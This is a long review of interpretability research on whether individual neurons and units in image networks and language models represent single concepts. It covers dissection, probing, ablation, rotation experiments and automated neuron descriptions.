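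Bau and colleagues tested the effect of width by tripling AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units and replacing the layers above it with a simple average. The new network had many more detectors and almost the same accuracy. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added little. The first increase in detectors would be expected if the original layer had too few units for each concept to have its own, though the change to the upper layers may have contributed. The plateau could mean that AlexNet can't separate any more concepts, or that separating more wouldn't help it classify scenes.

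The number and kind of detectors depended heavily on the training task. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than those trained on objects, probably because recognising a scene requires recognising many objects. Networks that learned from unlabelled data, for example by solving image puzzles, mostly had texture detectors and few object detectors. A network that learned to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never received colour as input. These results fit the team's hypothesis that units come to represent whatever concepts the task requires.

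Different random starting weights gave similar numbers of detectors. AlexNet trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training, had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output during training, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes. Batch normalisation alone does not guarantee few detectors, because ResNet also uses it and had the most.

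Zhou and colleagues also tracked how units changed when they took an AlexNet trained on objects and continued training it on scenes. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of the 256 units kept their concept. The team judged that 109 of the other 117 switched to a concept similar in shape, texture, colour or kind. One unit switched from responding to white dogs to responding to waterfalls. This resembles the spread to related patterns that Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, but the method records only one label per unit, so it cannot show whether the old meaning survived beside the new one.

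### What the list of labels misses

A unit that tracks a concept missing from Broden gets a low score, even if it responds only to that concept. Broden's labels are mostly objects, parts and scenes, so if unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1 detects V shapes, as Cammarata argues, it can be labelled only as a poor detector of cats or cars. In AlexNet, people described one unit as responding to horizontal lines, while Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk".

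The method can also make a unit that responds to several concepts appear to detect only one. It keeps only the best label and uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's outputs, where the toy models' mixed units often seemed to have a single meaning. The published examples include a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. The count of detectors can therefore be too high because some units have other meanings that the method misses, or too low because the label list lacks some concepts. The count is more reliable for comparing a layer with a rotated copy of itself, since both are tested with the same list and cutoff.

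Later methods relax some of these limits. The compositional explanations method searches for the combination of concepts that best matches a unit, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) develops it further. CLIP-Dissect replaces hand-drawn labels with a model trained on images and text, so researchers can test any list of words. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) notes that this loses information about where in the image a concept appears. CLIP-Dissect still gives each unit only one concept.

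None of these scores shows that the network uses a detector, which researchers later tested by switching such units off.

### Linear probes

A linear probe also needs labels, but it reads the whole layer at once. Neuroscientists had used such readouts on brain recordings before Alain adapted them to artificial networks in 2016, according to the short history in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Alain and his co-author Bengio trained simple linear classifiers on the intermediate layers. The researcher freezes the network, records a layer's activity h for many labelled inputs, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

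p = σ(w·h + b)

predicts whether the factor is present. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Repeating this at each layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

In a classifier, this curve should rise for the classes themselves, because the last step is a linear readout and training adapts the layers below it to make the classes linearly separable. A rising curve is therefore good evidence that the layers gradually rearrange the input into a simpler form. It is no evidence about individual units, because if a rotation Q changes the activity h to Qh, a probe with weights Qw gives exactly the same answers as the original probe with weights w. Probes would be just as accurate on the rotated AlexNet layer as on the original, even though rotation removed 80% of its concept detectors.

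High accuracy doesn't always require depth either. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trained probes for four concepts, one of them ambition, in the language model Llama-3-8B. For short passages, averaging the word embeddings before any layer had processed them gave 87% accuracy. This method failed for longer passages, which required the layers' computation. In short passages, a probe can therefore succeed largely because certain words signal the concept.

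A further objection is that the probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that predict parts of speech. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict the tags. Because the tags are random, a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, had low selectivity. Probes on its first layer were slightly more accurate for parts of speech, but those on its second layer were much more selective, so which layer appears to represent parts of speech better depends on the measure used.

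*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) rejects selectivity as a way to choose probes. Knowing a language involves memorising words as well as applying rules, so a probe should not be penalised for being able to memorise. If a more complex probe is more accurate, it gives a better picture of what information is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one, so this accuracy must depend on the representation as well as the probe's abilities.

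The two sides are partly answering different questions. The strongest available probe is the right tool for testing whether a layer contains some information, though even raw pixels can pass that test. Whether a network has separated its factors depends on how simply the information is arranged, so restricting the probe is reasonable when testing for separation. The most direct restriction for studying single units is to limit how many units the probe can use.

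### Probes limited to a few neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained probes to predict properties of text from at most k neurons in the feed-forward blocks. They tested more than 100 properties, from verb tense to programming language, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If one neuron predicts a property about as well as the whole layer does, the property may be unit-aligned.

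Researchers looked in the early layers of a language model for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms, such as "social security", but not to either word in other combinations. Many single neurons did this almost perfectly on the probing data. On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. Adding the outputs of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other sequence observed, because the neurons' other meanings did not coincide. This is an example of superposition in a real language model. It fits the theory well because the number of possible word sequences is enormous, but only one sequence of a given length can end at any position, so features of this kind never interfere by being active together. Roughly the first quarter of the layers also had the large weights and negative bias terms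 that the toy models associate with superposition.

In the middle layers, the team found neurons that responded to the broader context, such as French text or the programming language Go. One neuron responded to the word "return" only in Go code. These neurons seemed monosemantic, but the team stressed that this is almost impossible to prove, because a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in the data. For one neuron that looked like an excellent detector of scientific paper titles, titles accounted for less than half of its activity and section headings for most of the rest.

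In these language models, the early neurons are therefore more mixed than the later ones, whereas the early layers of InceptionV1 include some of the cleanest known units. As in the toy models, the rarity of the features may explain this better than depth, since any particular pair of words is rare in text.

Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, but the effect of size varied between properties. Some properties, including many facts about people, had a dedicated neuron only in larger models. Parts of speech and compound words required about the same number of neurons at every size. Other properties seemed to split, much as concepts did in Cammarata's larger image networks. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, so a probe for the general property needs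 more neurons. Gurnee and colleagues therefore warn that a property that needs several neurons is not necessarily in superposition. A probe for athletes might combine neurons that each respond to only one sport, and a probe for living female footballers might combine neurons for being alive, gender and football.

Another problem is that when two neurons usually rise and fall together, a sparse probe may keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different sample can reverse the choice. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examined this in Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, for neurons that supposedly track false statements. Of the 22 neurons that sparse probes selected, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with other inputs to the probe. The selection was only moderately stable when the data were resampled. So the few neurons that a probe selects can predict a behaviour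 without being the only ones that do, or the ones the model relies on.

Researchers still use the method. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) scores learned dictionaries of directions by how well their best one or five entries predict each of 113 properties of text. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sparsity using the model's behaviour instead of labels, and found that feed-forward neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

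### Three factors in one face network

Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) found that a layer can encode different factors in different ways. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, they recorded the 512 units in the second-to-last layer of a network trained to recognise people, using 22,357 images of 3,531 people. They measured how much of each unit's variance depended on the person's identity, the person's gender and the angle of the face, and how well random subsets of units predicted each factor.

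| Factor | Average share of a unit's variance | Result with all 512 units | Result with fewer units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 69.1% | almost perfect | still good with 16, above chance with 2 |
| Gender | 0.45% | 91.1% correct | gradual decline |
| Viewing angle | 0.20% | error of 7.35 degrees | no better than chance with 32 |

Gender shows how a distributed code works. It explains only 0.45% of the variance in a typical unit, so the average responses to men and women differ by about 0.13 standard deviations, and one unit is almost useless for telling them apart. If 512 such units vary independently, combining them increases the difference by the square root of their number, to about three standard deviations. With equally large groups and bell-shaped responses, that would classify about 94% of faces correctly, close to the measured 91.1%. With 16 units, the same calculation gives only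 about 61%.

Gender and viewing angle can therefore be read linearly from this layer, though neither lines up with individual units. Parde and colleagues also analysed the layer by its principal components. Most of the information about identity was in roughly the first 150 components, while gender was most concentrated between about 150 and 200, and viewing angle beyond 200. The components separated the three factors much better than the units did, though each factor was still spread across many components.

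They concluded that meaning in such a network lies in directions rather than single units. For identity, the data don't support so strong a conclusion. Identity covers thousands of people and isn't a single property that varies independently. It also determines gender, since a person's gender label stays the same across the photographs. A unit that tracked only nose width would also differ strongly between people. Without labels for such properties, the study can't show whether the units track them.

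### Directions that beat the units

The rotation experiment left open whether some axes are better than the units. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) searched for such axes by clustering the activity patterns in a layer and using each cluster's centre as a direction. They scored each unit or direction by how similar the five images that activated it most looked. Because their similarity measure predicted the choices of Zimmermann's participants reasonably well in early layers, they concentrated on an early layer of a ResNet trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object.

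The cluster directions scored higher than the layer's 256 units. They were also easier to predict when the test images came from the middle of the activity range instead of the extremes. The advantage was largest when the team compared images by colour and smaller when they compared them by object class.

This is consistent with the result from Bau and colleagues, who compared units with random mixtures, whereas Klindt and colleagues compared them with selected ones. Both results hold if units are easier to interpret than most directions but not the easiest available. Klindt's team also tested pairs of units, and the results fit this explanation. Adding two units usually gave a direction harder to interpret than the clearer of the two, but for a good fraction of pairs the sum was easier to interpret than either unit. The initially clearest units gained the least.

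The two studies conflict if one takes the rotation result to mean that units are the layer's natural parts. The strength of Klindt's evidence against that view depends on the method, which gives clusters an advantage. It groups images that produce similar activity, then scores directions higher when their top images look alike. The team found a similar gap in untrained networks, which have no learned features to explain it. Part of the gap therefore comes from the images and the method, and only comparing its size before and after training could isolate what the network has learned.

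In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran all three comparisons in 12 language models. They studied the residual stream, which in theory has no special axes. For each labelled property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is, they chose the coordinate that correlated with it most strongly and measured the correlation again on new examples. They repeated this after random rotations and after a rotation optimised for the purpose.

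For every type of property, the original coordinates had higher correlations than random ones in at least 9 of the 12 models, but the average difference was only 0.02 to 0.05. The optimised rotation was much better in all 12, and one rotation fitted to all 16 tasks did just as well as a different rotation for each property. These models therefore have a set of axes that matches familiar linguistic properties far better than their original coordinates do. In a separate comparison of models trained from different random seeds, the advantage of the original coordinates was close to zero before training and grew during training, so it is mostly learned. De Varda and colleagues note that in image networks, the original axes come much closer to the best rotation.

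The best axes also depend on the nonlinear function. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on 11 simple cognitive tasks. They then measured how selectively they could disrupt one of two unrelated tasks while sparing the other. With softplus units, a smooth version of the cut-off at zero, removing groups of units gave a selectivity of 0.59. With tanh units, which level off at both high and low inputs, removing groups of units gave 0.00, but removing groups of rotated axes gave 0.37. The tanh networks had separated the two tasks, though along axes that did not match their units.

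### Face cells in monkeys

The same disagreement arose over brain recordings. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* summarises Chang and Tsao's account of face cells in monkeys, which places faces in a space of about 50 shared axes. Each cell's response depends on where a face falls along a line through this space. The account leaves open whether these lines correspond to properties people would recognise.

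Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons*, argued that single neurons in the monkey brain represent separate, meaningful features. They trained β-VAEs, autoencoders with a penalty that encourages separate factors, on the faces the monkeys had seen. Individual units in these networks came to represent properties such as age, hairstyle or smiling. They then measured how well a single β-VAE unit explained the responses of each of 159 face cells. The match was as good as the match between the cells and subsets of themselves, which served as a ceiling. It became significantly worse when they replaced the cells with linear mixtures of cells, much as rotation had reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet. From just 12 matched cells, they reconstructed recognisable images of faces that the β-VAE had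 not seen in training.

Klindt and colleagues applied their clustering method to the same 159 cells. The cluster directions, which combine many cells, were more interpretable than single cells by the team's computed measure. They also matched the β-VAE units better than single cells did on standard measures of disentanglement, averaged over the 400 β-VAEs from the original study. The team concluded that single cells sometimes line up with separate factors, but that groups of cells tend to do so better.

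As with the artificial networks, both findings can be true. Higgins and colleagues showed that single cells generally match separate factors better than mixtures of cells do, while Klindt and colleagues found particular mixtures that match them better than single cells. But both teams used β-VAE units as the standard for separate factors. Locatello's experiments showed that what such a network learns depends heavily on the random seed, and there is no list of a face's true factors to check it against. Higgins and colleagues reduced this problem by ranking their networks on how well they agreed with one another, and the higher-ranked networks also matched the cells better.

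## Switching units off and tracing their effects

The comparisons with face cells and with labelled photographs show what a unit responds to, but a unit can respond to a concept without the network using it for that concept. The next layer may multiply the unit's output by weights close to zero, or other units may cancel it. Or the network may use a unit that responds to beds for some other property that beds have.

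Ablation tests whether a unit matters. A researcher fixes the unit's output at a constant, runs the rest of the network as before, and measures how much the answers change. The constant is usually zero or the unit's own average. Suppose a unit averages 2 and rises to 3 when the picture contains a dog. Fixing it at 2 removes only the information about dogs, while fixing it at 0 also removes the baseline of 2 that the later weights were trained with. Despite this extra change, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that zero did less damage than the average in its image classifiers, and so used zero.

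Removing a unit can fail to reveal its role if another unit does the same job. Suppose two units, u₁ and u₂, each output 1 when they detect snow, and a later unit computes max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 0.5). The later unit outputs 1.5 with both units, 0.5 with one and 0 with neither. If any positive value is enough for the answer "ski resort", removing one unit doesn't change the answer, but removing both does. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports effects like this in a small network trained on handwritten digits, where removing certain pairs of units did more damage than the two single removals added together.

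Another problem, raised in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), is that a trained network's weights developed with the ablated unit in place. Ablation therefore measures what that network loses without the unit. A network trained without such a unit might do the task equally well.

### Selective units in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than other units. They measured a unit's selectivity as

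(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average output for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that responds only to one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0. They then switched off each unit in turn and measured the increase in errors on test images.

Selective units were no more important than the rest. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Networks that generalised well also depended less on single units. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that generalised best withstood the removal of units better than the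 five that generalised worst. Batch normalisation made networks more robust to the removal of units and made their units less selective, which fits Network Dissection's finding that batch normalisation greatly reduced the number of concept detectors in AlexNet.

Selectivity for a class differs from selectivity for a factor, so these results do not necessarily undermine the practice of studying units that respond to recognisable things. Six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are animals, so a unit that output 1 for every animal and 0 for everything else would have a class selectivity of only 0.29. It would probably matter more than a frog detector, because it helps with more classes. Even if every unit tracks one factor, then, a unit can have low class selectivity and high importance. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had not examined selectivity for features. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in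 *Selectivity considered harmful*, cite a study by Ukita that did so for edge orientation and found that removing strongly orientation-selective units reduced accuracy more than removing weakly selective ones.

The measured effect of switching off a unit also depends on whether accuracy is averaged over all classes or measured for each one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but looked at each class separately. One unit in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Switching it off lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so it would be hard to detect from overall accuracy.

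Zhou and colleagues found that removing any one of more than half the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over ten points. Removing the ten units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, whereas removing random units made almost no difference. A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy, as Morcos had found, but a good predictor of the largest loss in any single class. The two studies' measurements therefore agree, and the losses in single classes explain why Morcos found so weak a link between selectivity and overall accuracy.

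Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested how few units a network needs to recognise a class. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on 365 kinds of scene. For the class "ski resort", the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the effect of removing larger sets.

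| Units removed | Ski resort or not (chance: 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held across all the classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, close to chance, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The team ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on different images, so the result isn't an accident of picking the units whose removal happened to do the most damage.

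This is strong evidence that the network uses these units, and that its information about each class is concentrated in a few of them. In a thoroughly mixed layer, every unit would carry a little information about every class, and no small set of units would matter greatly for one class but hardly at all for the rest. The units that mattered to many classes also matched labelled concepts best. We would expect this from a compositional hierarchy, because a tree detector can help the network recognize ski resorts, forests and parks.

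But the experiment does not show whether other axes would do even better. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares units with principal components in an AlexNet trained on objects. Explanations based on the components reflected the network's function more completely and were easier to understand.

Bau and colleagues also intervened on an image-generating network trained without labels. Switching off 20 units associated with trees removed more than half of the tree pixels from its pictures of churches. The other objects stayed, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had covered. Switching on 20 door units added a door where one was plausible, for example in place of a window, but not in the sky. The units therefore control trees and doors, but later layers combine their output with the surroundings to produce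 the picture.

Leavitt and Morcos intervened during training instead, adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity, to test whether a network needs to learn selective units in the first place. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that their follow-up work found more selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks (small changes designed to cause mistakes), while less selectivity made them more robust to natural disturbances of the image. The same paper reports that class-selective units matter for learning in the first passes through the training data, an early role that ablating a fully trained network can't detect.

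### The low point for language-model neurons

When researchers switch off a unit in an image network, they can check the effect on each class the network recognizes. Language models have no such list of classes, and researchers first tried to establish whether their neurons had describable meanings. In 2023, two large projects suggested that most did not.

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had one language model describe the neurons of an older one, GPT-2 XL. The first model then used each description to predict the neuron's activity word by word. According to Cammarata, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had a human rater score the neurons of a small, single-layer language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron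 scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

Bricken and colleagues believed that the layer used superposition, so they stopped treating neurons as the basic parts. They trained a dictionary with more features than the layer had neurons, and much of the field followed them.

Both numbers are indirect measures of how many things a neuron does. The first also depends on how well a 2023 language model could write and apply descriptions, and the second comes from an unusually small model. By October 2024, Choi, Huang and colleagues had published *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, with descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. This was clear progress, but a description can match an expert's and still be poor if neither the expert nor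 the automated method can describe the neuron well.

### A grammar circuit made of neurons

Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs for one well-defined task, without using descriptions of the neurons. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginning of a sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does" rather than "do". They paired each sentence with a version that changed the subject from singular to plural or vice versa. The outcome m was the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one.

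To find the neurons that mattered, they multiplied the change in each neuron's activation between the two sentences by the sensitivity of m to that activation. They kept the neurons with the largest results, the circuit, and replaced the activations of all other neurons with averages. A circuit's faithfulness is

(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

where m_full is the outcome for the intact model and m_none is the outcome with every neuron at its average. If the intact model favours the correct verb by 4, the fully ablated one by 0 and the circuit by 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. The opposite test, completeness, replaces only the circuit's own neurons and uses the same formula, so the ideal value is 0.

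Circuits of about 200 neurons, with a neuron counted separately at each position in the sentence, came close to the ideal values on both measures. The team chose the circuits using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same accuracy.

Earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders. Arora and colleagues traced the difference to where researchers had measured the model's activity and how they had estimated each neuron's influence. Previous researchers had measured the output of the feed-forward block, after its last set of weights has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this step gave circuits about 100 times smaller. A better estimation method, RelP, removed the remaining difference. It treats the model's nonlinear steps as multiplication by fixed amounts.

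The hundredfold difference is good evidence that the neurons' privileged basis matters in practice. The comparison is less clean than rotating AlexNet's layer, because the last weights also map the neurons into fewer dimensions.

The circuit is small, at 200 neurons, but it accounts only for the choice between two forms of a verb. The remaining neurons still supply their average activity, and attention runs as usual. The 200 neurons also need not be monosemantic, because neurons with several meanings can do this job as long as their other meanings don't come up in the test sentences. In a second task, naming the capital of the state a city is in, the team did find small sets of neurons with an identifiable role, such as linking the city to its state. Changing their activity changed the model's answer.

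### Removing the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues tested a whole model's dependence on its neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Like most recent language models, it has gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of their input, g and u, and output

a = u × g/(1 + e^(−g)).

If g is 4 and u is 2, the neuron's output a is about 7.9. If g is −4 and u is still 2, the gate is nearly closed and a is only −0.14. When the gate is open and u is negative, a is strongly negative, so a gated neuron can produce large values of either sign. The neuron then multiplies a by its output vector, a fixed list of weights, and adds the result to the residual stream.

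The model is also a mixture of experts. Each feed-forward layer contains many small blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). For every token, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest activations in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, that rise would lower the probability of the correct token by about 6% on average.

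This means that few neurons matter for any one token. It doesn't mean the model could do without the other 92%, because different neurons are strong for different tokens. A random mixture of the same activations would be much less concentrated. Its values would follow a bell curve, and the strongest 7.8% would hold only about 38% of the total squared activity. But any gated layer would show some concentration, because the gates push many activations close to zero whether or not the neurons are meaningful.

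Two weeks later, inneratom-ai published a reply based on 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss for every model and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose in every family.

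| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Both sides can therefore cite the same trend. The smaller share suggests that each neuron has a narrower role, while the larger number makes it harder to fully explain any single prediction. Larger models may use more neurons simply because they represent more properties of each word, so the rise doesn't imply that neurons are becoming messier. The 200 neurons of the grammar circuit explain only one contrast, which is a very different task from preserving everything the model predicts at a given token.

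In the reply, inneratom-ai also questions the original figure of 7.8%. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, but they left intact a shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert too, inneratom-ai found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough. The network is still sparse by either count, but less so than the original figure suggests.

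Another objection is that a neuron in an expert receives only the tokens the router sends there. If these are already similar, the neuron will look selective even if it does little sorting itself. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from how the tokens were grouped. The study didn't include this check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. Routing also can't explain results from dense models.

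### Counting a neuron's jobs

The most widely quoted figure comes from a dense model, Qwen3-32B. After preliminary audits, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of its poles had a single main job, though many of these also had minor, related uses. About 7% had two related jobs, and he could not yet explain the remaining 2–4%. In small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of the poles were not arbitrary mixtures. This standard is more lenient, because a pole with two related jobs also meets it.

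Cammarata himself warns that such figures depend on the threshold for counting weak activations. One of his examples is a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. Suppose such a neuron fires at strength 10 in 1,000 passages about the Titanic and at strength 2 in 9,000 passages about other voyages. Passages about the Titanic then make up 10% of its activations when all are counted. That share rises to 100% if activations below strength 5 are ignored.

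| Method of counting | Share that concerns the Titanic |
|---|---|
| Count every passage once | 10% |
| Weight passages by strength | 36% |
| Weight passages by squared strength | 74% |
| Count only passages above half the maximum strength | 100% |

Cutoffs based on rank differ because they depend on how often the neuron fires weakly. The strongest 10% of this neuron's firings all concern the Titanic, but half of the strongest 20% concern other voyages. A neuron that fires weakly more often would fail at a stricter cutoff, even if its strong firings were equally pure.

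The ablation results give a reason to favour strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect on later layers when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Weak activations have little effect individually, and removing most of them together raises loss by only 2.9%. Still, a description of the strong activations leaves out whatever the model does with the weak ones.

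Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the score. If a neuron's positive pole detects one thing and its negative pole detects something unrelated, it counts as two clean poles even though the neuron has two meanings. The toy model stored two rare features in the same way, in opposite directions of a single dimension, and Elhage and colleagues treated this as a basic case of superposition. A high share of clean poles therefore helps anyone trying to interpret a network, but doesn't by itself rule out superposition.

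Researchers may also disagree about what counts as one concept. If a neuron responds to the same idiom in two languages, some might count one meaning and others two. An automated tool had assigned "unrelated jobs" to the Titanic neuron, but Cammarata found that these were often cases where "boat" was about to come next. The tool had looked only at the preceding text. He considers the exact percentage less important than why things share a neuron, and attributes most of the remaining mixtures to recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that responds to one pattern comes to respond to related ones during training.

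Tigges and colleagues tried to make the count depend less on an observer's sense of similarity. For each firing of a neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". Passages that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Others had several, and the team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

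*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shifts the focus from what makes a neuron fire to what it contributes to the model's output. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two questions have almost nothing in common as inputs, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". The automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

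Because a neuron always adds the same output vector, multiplied by a positive or negative number, it can't add one concept for hackers and an unrelated one for theologians unless the sign changes. But the vector could combine two unrelated concepts, so that the neuron adds both each time. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons did this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

This makes many polysemantic neurons easier to understand, but the earlier studies tested a different claim, and the figures from 2023 and 2026 measure different things. A unit that tracks a single factor should respond when, and only when, that factor is present. The John neuron promotes one word but has several triggers, so someone who sees it fire knows which word it promotes but not whether the text is about software or scripture.

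| Source | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Neurons whose activity a written description predicts | about 1.7% |
| Bricken and colleagues | Median rating of a neuron by a person | 0 out of 14 |
| Cammarata | Poles with one main job | about 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons with one mode, or one that dominates causally | a majority |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases with two unrelated concepts written at once | about 1% or fewer |

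The two groups of studies differ in their models, tools and questions, so the table's 1.7% and 90% are not on the same scale. Applying the 2023 prediction test to Qwen3-32B and Cammarata's audit to GPT-2 XL would show how much each change contributed to the gap. inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study to check the 90% figure.

### Predicting neurons from written descriptions

Counting a neuron's jobs depends on someone's judgement, but a description of the neuron can be tested by using it to predict when the neuron fires. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a description of each. Using only that description, a second model judged with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. This was a fairly easy test because the comparison passages were random text. A description that gives only the topic is enough to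 tell a passage about Colorado from a random one, but telling it from a passage about Utah would take a more exact description.

In the second test, which used ablation, the researchers switched off a neuron, had the judge predict its activation at each token from the description, and substituted the predicted values. If the description captures what the neuron does for the model, the substitution should repair the damage from switching it off. At high activations, it repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This is the best piece of evidence for the neuron descriptions, because a vague account of the topic would give the wrong values at most tokens and repair much less. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, which suggests that their descriptions captured a cause of the firing and not just a correlate.

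testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replied that such results depend on the text that researchers test. An explanation is most useful where a model might do something unexpected, and ordinary text contains few such situations. The reply, which is pseudonymous, proposes trying patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, random gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The objection has a precedent in the neurons for compound terms, which looked far less specific once Gurnee and colleagues tested them on a wider range of text. A rare mode like the one for tornadoes is also easy to miss in a small sample.

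Another weakness of automated pipelines is that they always produce some answer. A clustering method returns clusters for any data, and a language model will describe any set of passages. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social perception in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For the neuron studies, an obvious alternative is an untrained copy of the same model, which should fail the repair test if the descriptions reflect something learned in training.

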